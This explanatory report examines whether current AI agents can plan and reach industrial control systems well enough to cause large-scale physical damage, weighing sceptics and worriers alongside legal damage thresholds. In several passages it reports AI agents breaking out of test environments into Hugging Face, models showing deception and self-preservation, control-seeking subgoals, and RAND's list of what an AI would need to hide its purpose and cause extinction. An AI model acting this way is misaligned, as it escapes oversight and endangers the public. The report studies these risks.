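# Whether current AI systems have the planning ability and the access to infrastructure to cause large-scale physical damage

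## The question and the terms it turns on

Whether current artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause large-scale physical damage is disputed in AI safety, the field that studies how such systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it. The dispute mostly concerns large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can now also write software, operate other programs and work through tasks with many steps. People who warn of a near-term catastrophe usually assume that these systems can complete a long plan and that they can reach the machinery that runs power, water and industry. These assumptions are independent, because a system that plans well cannot flood a town if it has no access to the pumps, and a simple program that controls the pumps could do so without any planning.

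The evidence that current AI systems can cause large-scale physical damage is strongest for planning and for breaking into computer networks. It is weaker for manipulating industrial equipment, and weakest for getting past the devices that protect that equipment and for turning damage at one site into a disaster. The answer also depends on how much damage counts as large-scale and whether a person is directing the AI system.

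### Agents, plans and subgoals

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model issues a command, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes back to the model as new text, which the model uses to choose its next action. What the agent can affect depends on its tools. An agent with only a search engine can only read, while a command line on a server lets it change or delete whatever its account permits.

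Suppose a shop's website has gone down and the owner tells an agent to restore it. The agent requests the home page and gets an error. It splits the job into smaller goals: find the part that failed, repair it, and confirm that customers can order again. The logs show that the web server is working but the database has stopped. The agent tries to restart the database and fails because the disk is full. It then finds old backup files filling the disk, copies them to other storage, deletes the originals, starts the database and places a test order.

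Multi-step planning means choosing and ordering actions towards a distant goal, and revising them when one fails. In the example, the copying had to come before the deletion, and the plan had to change when the restart failed. Subgoal decomposition means breaking a goal into smaller goals that the agent can reach and check one at a time. "The database accepts connections" is a good subgoal because a single command shows whether it holds.

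Checking matters because errors compound. If a task has *n* steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. If the agent notices every failure and gets one more try, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the whole task about 95% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and some mistakes, such as deleting the only backup or setting off an alarm, allow no second try. Researchers therefore prefer to measure planning on whole tasks. They often report a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human.

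OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to judge how dangerous its models are, calls the form of planning ability most relevant to catastrophe "Long-range Autonomy". This means carrying out a long sequence of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, and it includes manipulating people whose help is needed. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations, divides this ability into tiers. They range from a model that reliably completes complex tasks of many steps but falls short of human experts to one that outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

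### From the sensor to the control room

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines operational technology (OT) as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices that do. OT includes building automation, transport systems and industrial control systems. Industrial control systems are the computers, networks and devices that run physical processes such as refining oil or treating water.

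In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends it as an electrical signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged industrial computer. The PLC reads its inputs, runs a short program, sets its outputs and starts again, typically many times a second. It starts a pump if the level falls below two metres and stops it at four metres. In this kind of closed-loop control, the outputs act on the process directly, without anyone approving each step. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software sits above the PLCs and lets operators in a control room monitor a plant or a whole network of sites. An operator can use it to raise the four-metre limit or stop the pump manually. If the SCADA software fails, the PLC usually keeps following its last instructions, so an intruder who crashes the software does not necessarily affect the water.

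Most operators separate the office network, which handles email, billing and internet access, from the plant network. A firewall, or a buffer zone between two firewalls, lets through only certain kinds of traffic, and some plants keep no permanent electronic link at all. The separation is rarely perfect, since managers want production figures and equipment makers want to service their machines remotely. It still matters because a foothold (a first point of access inside a network, from which further steps are possible) in the office network does not by itself let an intruder control a valve. An intruder who reaches the plant network, though, may find old devices that accept commands without checking who sent them. Plants cannot stop for every software update, so NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) treats performance, reliability and safety as requirements that any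 security measure must respect.

The last layer is the protection system, equipment that trips (shuts down) a process when it leaves safe limits. It often has its own sensors and logic, separate from the normal controls, so that one fault or intruder does not disable both. Some protection involves no computer, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens when a boiler's pressure climbs too high. An attacker who commands a dangerous pressure may therefore stop the boiler rather than make it explode. But these systems protect the equipment and the people near it, and do not guarantee that service continues. In a power grid, each line or generator that trips pushes load onto the others, and a blackout can consist almost entirely of trips by protective devices that are working correctly.

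### How much damage is large-scale

There is no agreed figure for how much damage makes an event large-scale rather than a bad industrial accident. One leading AI developer and legislators in two US states have each set a threshold for their own purposes, and the thresholds differ widely.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, rests on the term "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses above $1 billion. (A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.) The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model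 does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The number 50 was a drafting choice. An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of the bill that set the threshold at more than 100 people.

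New York made a similar change. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the term "critical harm". According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), this covered events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original article and replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", using California's figures. It also excludes lost equity value, such as a fall in a victim's share price, from the damage total. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

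OpenAI sets a much higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it chose a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. Even at the lowest reading, 2,000 people and $200 billion, its thresholds are 40 and 200 times California's. Yet in its governance framework, OpenAI uses more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or loss, and explains that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. The higher threshold may not last, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

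The thresholds also differ in the kind of loss that counts. Both state laws include intangible property, so destroying a billion dollars' worth of data could meet their thresholds even if no equipment were damaged. "Economic damage" is broader and includes lost production. Large-scale *physical* damage is narrower and covers only death, injury or physical destruction at or above one of these thresholds. The hypothetical events below show how the choice of threshold affects which events count. The comparison is by size alone and leaves aside what the model did.

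| Imagined event | More than 50 people or $1 billion | 100 people or $1 billion | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic gas escapes from one chemical works; 70 people die or suffer serious injury; $50 million in damage | Yes | No | No |
| Generators fail beyond repair at several power stations; nobody is hurt; $3 billion in damage | Yes | Yes | No |
| A region loses power for ten days; 30 people die; $20 billion in lost output but little broken equipment | Only if lost output counts | Only if lost output counts | No |
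| A large country loses power for months; many thousands die | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Damage to a single badly placed site can be enough to meet the lower thresholds, so the argument there depends on whether an AI system could do lasting harm at one site. Meeting OpenAI's threshold requires damage to an exceptionally dangerous site, such as a large dam above a city, damage to many sites at once, or a spreading failure that engineers cannot quickly repair. Someone could consistently believe that current systems can cause the first event in the table but are far from being able to cause the last.

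### Who or what is acting

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three situations that call for different evidence.

In the first, an AI system acts on its own and causes harm that nobody asked for. It may pursue the harm as a goal, or cause it as a by-product of pursuing some other goal by means its operators never authorised. The system has to supply everything itself, including the inclination, and has to keep people from noticing and stopping it.

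In the second case, a person uses an AI system to do harm. The person intends the harm and can fill gaps in the system's ability by stealing a password, buying equipment or explaining to it how a plant works. The system may do anything from answering questions to running nearly the whole operation. Safeguards matter a great deal here, because developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to catch what gets through. They matter less with an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters and anyone can then run it without those safeguards.

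In the third situation, an operator legitimately puts an AI system in charge of equipment and the system fails, for example by misreading a sensor or by pursuing its assigned target in a way that wrecks the plant. There is no attack, so the system needs no skill at intrusion and hardly any at planning. The danger depends on how much authority the operator has given it, and especially on whether it controls the equipment in closed loop or only advises a person who then acts.

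OpenAI plans separately for the first two, with one set of safeguards against malicious users and another against misaligned models, whose aims differ from those their developers intended. The legal definitions cover the three situations unevenly. The legislative findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 mention both malicious uses and malfunctions. But on a plain reading, if an AI system authorized to run a power grid blacks out a city by mistake, this falls outside "catastrophic risk" regardless of the death toll, because the system has not committed a cyberattack or evaded anyone's control. An attack on a power station by a person who uses an AI system only for advice also falls outside it, unless the attack involves one of the listed kinds of weapon. A forecast about catastrophic risk in the statutory sense therefore leaves out much of what would worry an engineer.

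### The chain from plan to disaster

For an AI system that starts outside a plant and has to do everything itself, the route to large-scale damage has five links.

1. **Hold a plan.** The system keeps to a distant goal over many steps and recovers when a step fails.
2. **Enter a network.** It gains a foothold and works its way to the computers that command the plant. Researchers test this on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attack and defence, often with safeguards disabled, that is, without the refusals and filters of the public version. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* assigns to a model for the first time, belongs mainly to this link.
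3. **Affect equipment.** It changes what pumps, valves, breakers or motors do. This takes knowledge of the particular process, since a valid command may do nothing worse than spoil a batch.
4. **Defeat protection.** It stops the protection system from tripping the process, or finds a kind of harm against which that system does not guard.
5. **Reach scale.** The damage passes the chosen threshold, because the site is unusually dangerous, because many sites fail together, or because the failure spreads faster than people can contain it.

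If *p*₁ is the probability of completing the first link, *p*₂ the probability of completing the second given the first, and so on, then the probability that one attempt succeeds is the product *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄*p*₅, which can never exceed the smallest of the five. With invented values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the product is 0.36%. If the first two links were certain, it would still be only 0.5%. So if the later links really are that unlikely to be completed, even large improvements in planning and hacking would change the total very little.

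This arithmetic can understate the danger in two ways. First, an attacker can try more than once, and 200 independent attempts at 0.36% each would give about an even chance of at least one success. That figure probably overstates the chance, because a safety valve that defeats one attempt will probably defeat the next. Second, not every route uses every link. An AI system that already runs the equipment starts at the third link, a human accomplice can supply any of them, and an attacker who wants a blackout may not need to defeat protection at all.

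## The case that current AI systems fall short

People who think current AI systems could not cause a catastrophe give different reasons. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Subbarao Kambhampati doubt that language models plan in any full sense. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus grants that they finish long tasks but thinks they fail too often for anyone to rely on them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, argue that a capable system still has little power unless people give it some. RAND, a US research organisation, published a study in 2025 of what an AI would have to control to wipe out humanity. The first two objections mainly concern whether AI systems can keep to a plan, while the last two mainly concern equipment and scale.

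Most of these critics commented again in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some changed their minds about hacking, but none agreed that current systems are close to causing a physical disaster through a plan of their own.

### Whether language models plan at all

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an agent that plans with a world model, which predicts how the world will look after a given action. The agent predicts where several sequences of actions lead, scores the outcomes against its goal and chooses the best sequence. Language models learn to predict the next word, and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now runs the company AMI Labs, thinks they lack an adequate world model for this kind of planning.

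He has also argued since 2023 that errors compound from word to word, as they do across the steps of a long task. If each word carried a 1% risk of error, fewer than one in a hundred 500-word answers would be correct. This is the weaker of his two arguments, because it assumes that an answer can't recover from an error, and models now write working programs far longer than 500 words.

At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, LeCun said language models are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). He favours world models, which build an internal representation of their surroundings and try to anticipate how the physical world will change. In Seoul on 12 October, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that, outside mathematics and software development,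 current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

That exception is important here because breaking into a network is mostly software work. LeCun's remaining argument is that these systems understand the physical world poorly. If he is right, an agent might get into a water company's control network but have little idea which valve to turn or what turning it would do.

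Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, uses "planning" in an older technical sense, to mean finding a sequence of permitted actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, he and his colleagues argued that language models cannot do this by themselves and cannot reliably check their own plans. Part of the evidence came from puzzles about stacking blocks. When the researchers replaced the names of the objects and moves with arbitrary words, without changing the logic, success rates fell sharply. This suggests the models had been recalling plans from similar text instead of working them out. Kambhampati and his colleagues proposed having the model suggest a plan and a separate program check it against the rules, returning any errors to the model until a plan passes.

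Later that year, Kambhampati and two colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and found that it did far better than earlier models on the same puzzles. It still scored well below 100% on the harder versions, and its plans were not guaranteed to be correct.

This argument works poorly against catastrophe because it concerns a model on its own, while the systems people worry about are agents. Marcus himself stresses the difference. In an interview published on 7 November 2026, which Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) discusses, he said that since late 2023 companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming while letting the public believe that the results came entirely from bigger models. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, and researchers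 at two universities estimated that 98.4% of that code was infrastructure around the basic agent loop. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would lose track of its task.

A forecast of damage depends on whether anything in the loop can check each step, regardless of whether the model or the surrounding program is responsible for the result. An intruder in a computer network gets such checks easily, because a password either works or it doesn't. Someone trying to wreck a boiler gets far fewer, since a command to a live plant may be irreversible and its effect may depend on equipment the agent cannot see. Kambhampati's objection is therefore weak for the second link of the chain and considerably stronger for the third and fourth.

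### The 50% bar

Marcus's best-known objection is to a graph of leading models' time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In May 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, and alarmed posts followed. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus pointed out that the figure is for software tasks that the model completes half the time. He called 50% "a low bar" and wrote that a graph based on it "does not address reliable performance."

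In a simple model, the length of task an agent can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose an agent is equally likely in every minute to make a mistake that causes the task to fail, and that it completes half of all 16-hour tasks. It would reach 95% success only on tasks of about 71 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. A plan with three 16-hour stages in a row would succeed one time in eight. Real failure rates are not constant, so these numbers illustrate Marcus's point but do not measure any real AI system.

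METR concedes much of this. In January, METR (2026) explained that the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. The error bars are also wide, with the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 having a range from under 2 hours to over 20. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not report a 99% figure because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones, for which it is hard to get reliable human times. The figure that Marcus complains is missing is therefore absent partly because it is hard to measure. Its absence does not show that reliability is poor, although METR's 80% horizons are, as he says, much lower.

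Reliability also matters less to an attacker than to a business, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Three independent tries with a 50% chance each give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. Marcus's point holds where a mistake cannot be repaired, for instance because it sets off an alarm or triggers a safe shutdown of the plant. It also holds for a plan in which many separate stages must all succeed on the same day.

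In the same post, he raised another doubt that applies better to physical damage. He argued that the methods behind the recent gains probably work best in coding and mathematics, where a program can formally verify an answer. Progress there may not carry over to messier problems.

By October Marcus's tone had changed. On 5 October he warned that AI would cost human lives and that leaving companies to police themselves left infrastructure vulnerable, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Five days later, after news of further incidents at Anthropic, he demanded that companies withdraw open-ended agents with internet access, "just like a car with defective brakes" (Marcus, 2026, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*). These warnings are compatible with his earlier "no need (yet?) to panic".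 Frequent mistakes make an agent less able to carry out a long, deliberate attack, but more dangerous if someone has already put it in charge of equipment such as a power grid. Marcus repeated the charge of unreliability on 13 November in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), mostly as an argument about profits, while allowing that "there is an argument that things are improving."

Skorburg wrote in *Will AI Harm Us?* (15 October 2026) that the gap between what agents can do and what they can do reliably protects people from a sudden AI takeover "for now anyway". He does not expect the gap to last forever, and nobody knows when it will close.

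### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor start their analysis with society rather than the model. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of." They distinguish invention, innovation and adoption, which forecasts often merge. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is the decision by a person or a firm to use them. These happen at different speeds, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

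They argue that institutions adopt AI most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Their evidence includes a list of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these programs relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used the kind of neural network behind language models. A chemical plant would probably be at least as cautious about using AI in its reactor controls as insurers are about using it to score applications.

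The essay also distinguishes a system's capability from its power to change its environment. That power depends on both the system and its surroundings, and people control the surroundings. A model that could in principle run a refinery has no power over one until somebody connects it, even if it passes harder tests.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe through outside controls without also getting its aims right. The evidence from prediction software is limited because it mostly describes what institutions did before language models were any good. How far industry has connected language models to its systems is a separate question.

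The argument has a bigger gap when it comes to attacks. Slow adoption limits the accidents that follow when an operator hands over control, but it does little to stop an intruder, who uses existing connections and does not need a manager's approval. Against an intruder, the distinction between capability and power amounts to a claim that the firewalls, separate networks and protection systems around a plant are good enough to keep a skilled attacker from gaining power over it. That may well be true of only some plants, and a general theory of how technology spreads cannot show which ones.

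Narayanan and Kapoor partly accepted this on 14 September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They wrote that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing a model. They also said they had underplayed how uneven AI progress is, and so underestimated how quickly it could advance in a field such as cybersecurity. They now consider hacking an especially urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously, and they think agents might soon make widespread attacks possible.

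They did not give up the wider theory. They think the agents in the recent incidents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, so the warning came early, with little harm done. They see this as support for their belief that dangers from AI will grow gradually enough for people to respond. LeCun is more dismissive. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did what people had asked of them, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed." Even if he is entirely right, and better precautions would have stopped the agents, they may still have had the ability to do harm.

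### What an AI would need in order to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team did this by trying to find such a scenario. Vermeer began the work as a sceptic. He wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom."

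The study examined three routes to human extinction. In the first, an AI helps to start a nuclear war. The researchers judged that even using all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are numerous, scattered and adaptable. In the second, an AI spreads an engineered disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, and although a combination of pathogens might kill more, the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. In the third, an AI deliberately heats the planet by releasing industrial quantities of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. The researchers could not rule out extinction, but they thought it would be immensely hard to bring about.

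From these cases they drew four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its purpose for long enough;
- the ability to keep going after the humans who maintain it are gone.

The list is useful, but extinction is a much higher bar than large-scale physical damage. A nuclear war that left a billion people alive would not count as extinction in RAND's analysis, yet it would far exceed the thresholds in the California law. If the bar is 50 deaths, the fourth requirement disappears because the AI no longer has to outlast anyone, and the third shrinks to hiding for hours or days. If a human directs the attack, the AI doesn't need its own objective either. Only the second requirement, control of physical systems, remains in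 full. The Sociable similarly summarised the report as finding that AI was unlikely to end humanity by itself but could do considerable damage if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in June 2025 that an AI which had gained control over people would not need to operate the machinery itself. It could order some of them to kill the others, or to build weapons under a false pretext, and it could take as long as it liked. This is a fair objection to RAND's reasoning about extinction, but present systems would first have to gain control over a population, which is surely harder than gaining control over a chemical plant.

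### Multiplying the links

These objections are stronger together because a sceptic does not have to show that any one link is impossible. If each of the five links had, for illustration, a 50% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold only about 3% of the time. A disaster story can therefore be improbable even when every step in it is believable. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly asks readers to examine the actual pathways to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking estimates of its probability. The sceptics' own calculation should be examined in the same way.

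The obvious problem is repetition, because copies of an agent are now cheap to run. If 100 attempts were fully independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 96%. Whether they are independent depends on what the 50% stands for. It may describe luck, as when an agent guesses correctly on half its attempts. It may also describe ignorance. For example, perhaps nobody outside a plant knows whether its safety valves can be defeated from a computer, and the odds seem even. Whether the valves can be defeated is the same on every attempt, so the attempts are not fully independent. The next table keeps the chance of success on a single attempt at 3.1% and varies how many of the five links have the same outcome every time.

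| Links that are the same for every attempt | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 96% |
| One | 3.1% | 50% |
| Three | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| All five | 3.1% | 3.1% |

A single fixed barrier cuts the result for 100 attempts roughly in half. In practice attackers can also change targets, and if one plant in fifty has a badly arranged protection system, getting past the barrier becomes a matter of chance again for attackers who search many plants. Defenders also adapt, and if they notice a failed attempt, they may close the route for everyone.

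The links may also depend on one another, which can raise the chance of passing all of them. If an AI system is equally likely to be generally skilled or generally clumsy, and a skilled one passes each link 90% of the time and a clumsy one 10%, then each link taken separately has a 50% chance. But the chance of passing all five is about 30%, nearly ten times the roughly 3% that the sceptic gets by multiplying, because a system that passes the first link is probably skilled. Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes success at the earlier links, which people who estimate the links one at a time tend to forget.

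In August 2015, the political forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at roughly a 2% chance. Trump won the nomination. One result cannot prove a 2% forecast wrong, but a candidate who survives the early stages becomes more likely to survive the later ones. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this pattern of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. He adds that a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and overlooking the other ways it could happen.

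The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether at least one link is a barrier that most targets share and that skill at the other links does not help to overcome. Protection that involves no computer is a good candidate, as is the step from one damaged site to many, at least where the sites run different equipment. The argument is strong for a system that starts without access, works without human help and has to meet OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, and it stays fairly strong even if the system can make repeated attempts. It is much weaker for the California threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where one badly protected site among thousands might be enough. It hardly applies when a person supplies the missing access or an operator has already given the system control.

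## The case that current AI systems are capable, or nearly so

People who think the danger is already here, or only months away, mostly point to hacking. The strongest models can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and turn them into working attacks without anyone guiding each step. Human hackers have disrupted power and water supplies, so an AI system with the same skills could presumably do the same at many more sites. Few who hold this view claim that an AI system could wreck a power station today with no human help. Their forecasts depend on how fast the models are improving and how soon new abilities reach people who would misuse them.

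### Hinton, Bengio and Amodei

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun but are far more worried than he is. Both have made more cautious claims about present systems than about future ones. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and in his speech at the Nobel banquet that December he said criminals were already using AI for phishing, or tricking people into giving up passwords and the like. In the near future, he said, people might use it to create new viruses, or weapons that decide whom to kill. He put the threat from machines more intelligent than humans in the longer term.

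His argument for that last threat is that an AI system that can set its own subgoals will tend to seek control, even if nobody asked it to, because more control helps with almost any goal. This is a reason to expect a capable system to misbehave, but it doesn't establish whether any present system could damage a turbine.

When Bengio launched LawZero, an AI safety research non-profit, in June 2025, he said that leading models were already developing dangerous abilities and behaviours, including deception, hacking and self-preservation. His examples came largely from experiments and showed what models would try to do, not how much damage they could cause.

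He also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, published in February 2026. The report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. However, they were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. The report also found that AI could help with many steps of a cyberattack but could not yet reliably carry out a long, multi-stage attack by itself. An AI system would need to carry out such an attack to reach a power company's equipment from outside without human help. So at the start of 2026, the most authoritative review, under a chairman known for his warnings, did not support the claim that current systems were capable. Its finding on cyberattacks now looks outdated, because newer models have since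 completed long attacks on simulated networks.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most specific forecasts, and they grew more urgent during 2026. In a January essay he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023," as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that his company's model Claude Mythos Preview had already shown that leading models could potentially disrupt critical infrastructure and the financial sector. He thought biological risks might soon follow and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". He compared current AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if designed or operated badly, and reserved the comparison with nuclear materials for systems that may come later.

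In a September 2026 essay, written after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a large set of hijacked computers under one controller). It might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to the passages quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. His forecast covers March to September 2027. He acknowledged that the incident had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage, but said that a swarm with greater capabilities and similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. This implies that the agents of July 2026 were not capable enough to cause one. He told CBS News that people need not panic today but that the industry had to slow down, according to WLTV's *Amodei*.

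The loss Amodei describes, hundreds of billions of dollars, would reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. But a botnet consists of computers, and most of that loss would probably come from interrupted business rather than physical damage. His forecast covers the first two links of the chain well but mostly leaves out the other three, which concern equipment, protection and scale.

### OpenAI's Critical level

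OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write programs that exploit them, all without human intervention. (A hardened system is one its owners have deliberately made difficult to attack.) The second is to devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal."

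The second condition is largely a definition of planning. Someone names a goal, such as obtaining a company's secret designs, and the model has to produce the whole plan. A model could meet the first condition without being very good at planning, just as a locksmith can open doors without knowing how to organise a burglary.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. This was a precaution based on preliminary tests. On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' programs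 in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it produced an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the operating system.

This is strong evidence for the first condition. OpenAI's summary of the decision closely follows that condition, and its announcement describes no test in which Astra received only a goal and ran a whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, produced better evidence of planning in December, when Astra broke into a simulated company network where the testers had not planted a way in.

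Some restrictions began before the designation. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and it separately stopped certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It also held back its largest training run until 28 August. On 3 September it released the model widely, describing it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". Only a small group of testers got the strongest hacking abilities at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. Everyone else gets the model with refusals, filters, and monitors that read its reasoning and stop unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these checks might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

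In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and stopping those depends on the filters around the model. For someone trying to misuse the public version, those filters matter at least as much as what Astra can do in a laboratory.

### Official warnings in Britain and the United States

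The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, renewed its warnings in December 2026 after AISI's test. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. He cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that it gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He advised organisations in general to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot update or monitor. The advice about old systems suits industrial sites particularly well.

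A month earlier, the NCSC's annual review found that AI had not enabled a new class of attack in any of the real incidents where the centre saw attackers using it, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. The centre expects AI mainly to make familiar attacks faster and more numerous. The centre's claim is much more modest than Amodei's, though a familiar attack on a badly defended water company can still do harm.

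The FBI's clearest statement about physical effects concerns hospitals. Andrew Bailey, then its co-deputy director, said in April 2026 that when criminals lock a hospital's computers, ambulances have to go elsewhere and cancer and heart treatment is delayed. "We're talking about physical harm to patients and the American public," he said, in EIN Presswire's *FBI Co-deputy Director Andrew Bailey discusses current cyber and physical threats*. He was describing such attacks in general, most of them by Russian-speaking gangs, and he said separately that attackers now use AI to automate scouting and the early stages of an intrusion. Together, the two remarks suggest that AI-assisted attacks could cause deaths without involving industrial equipment, although deaths spread over many hospitals and months would not easily count as a single catastrophic event.

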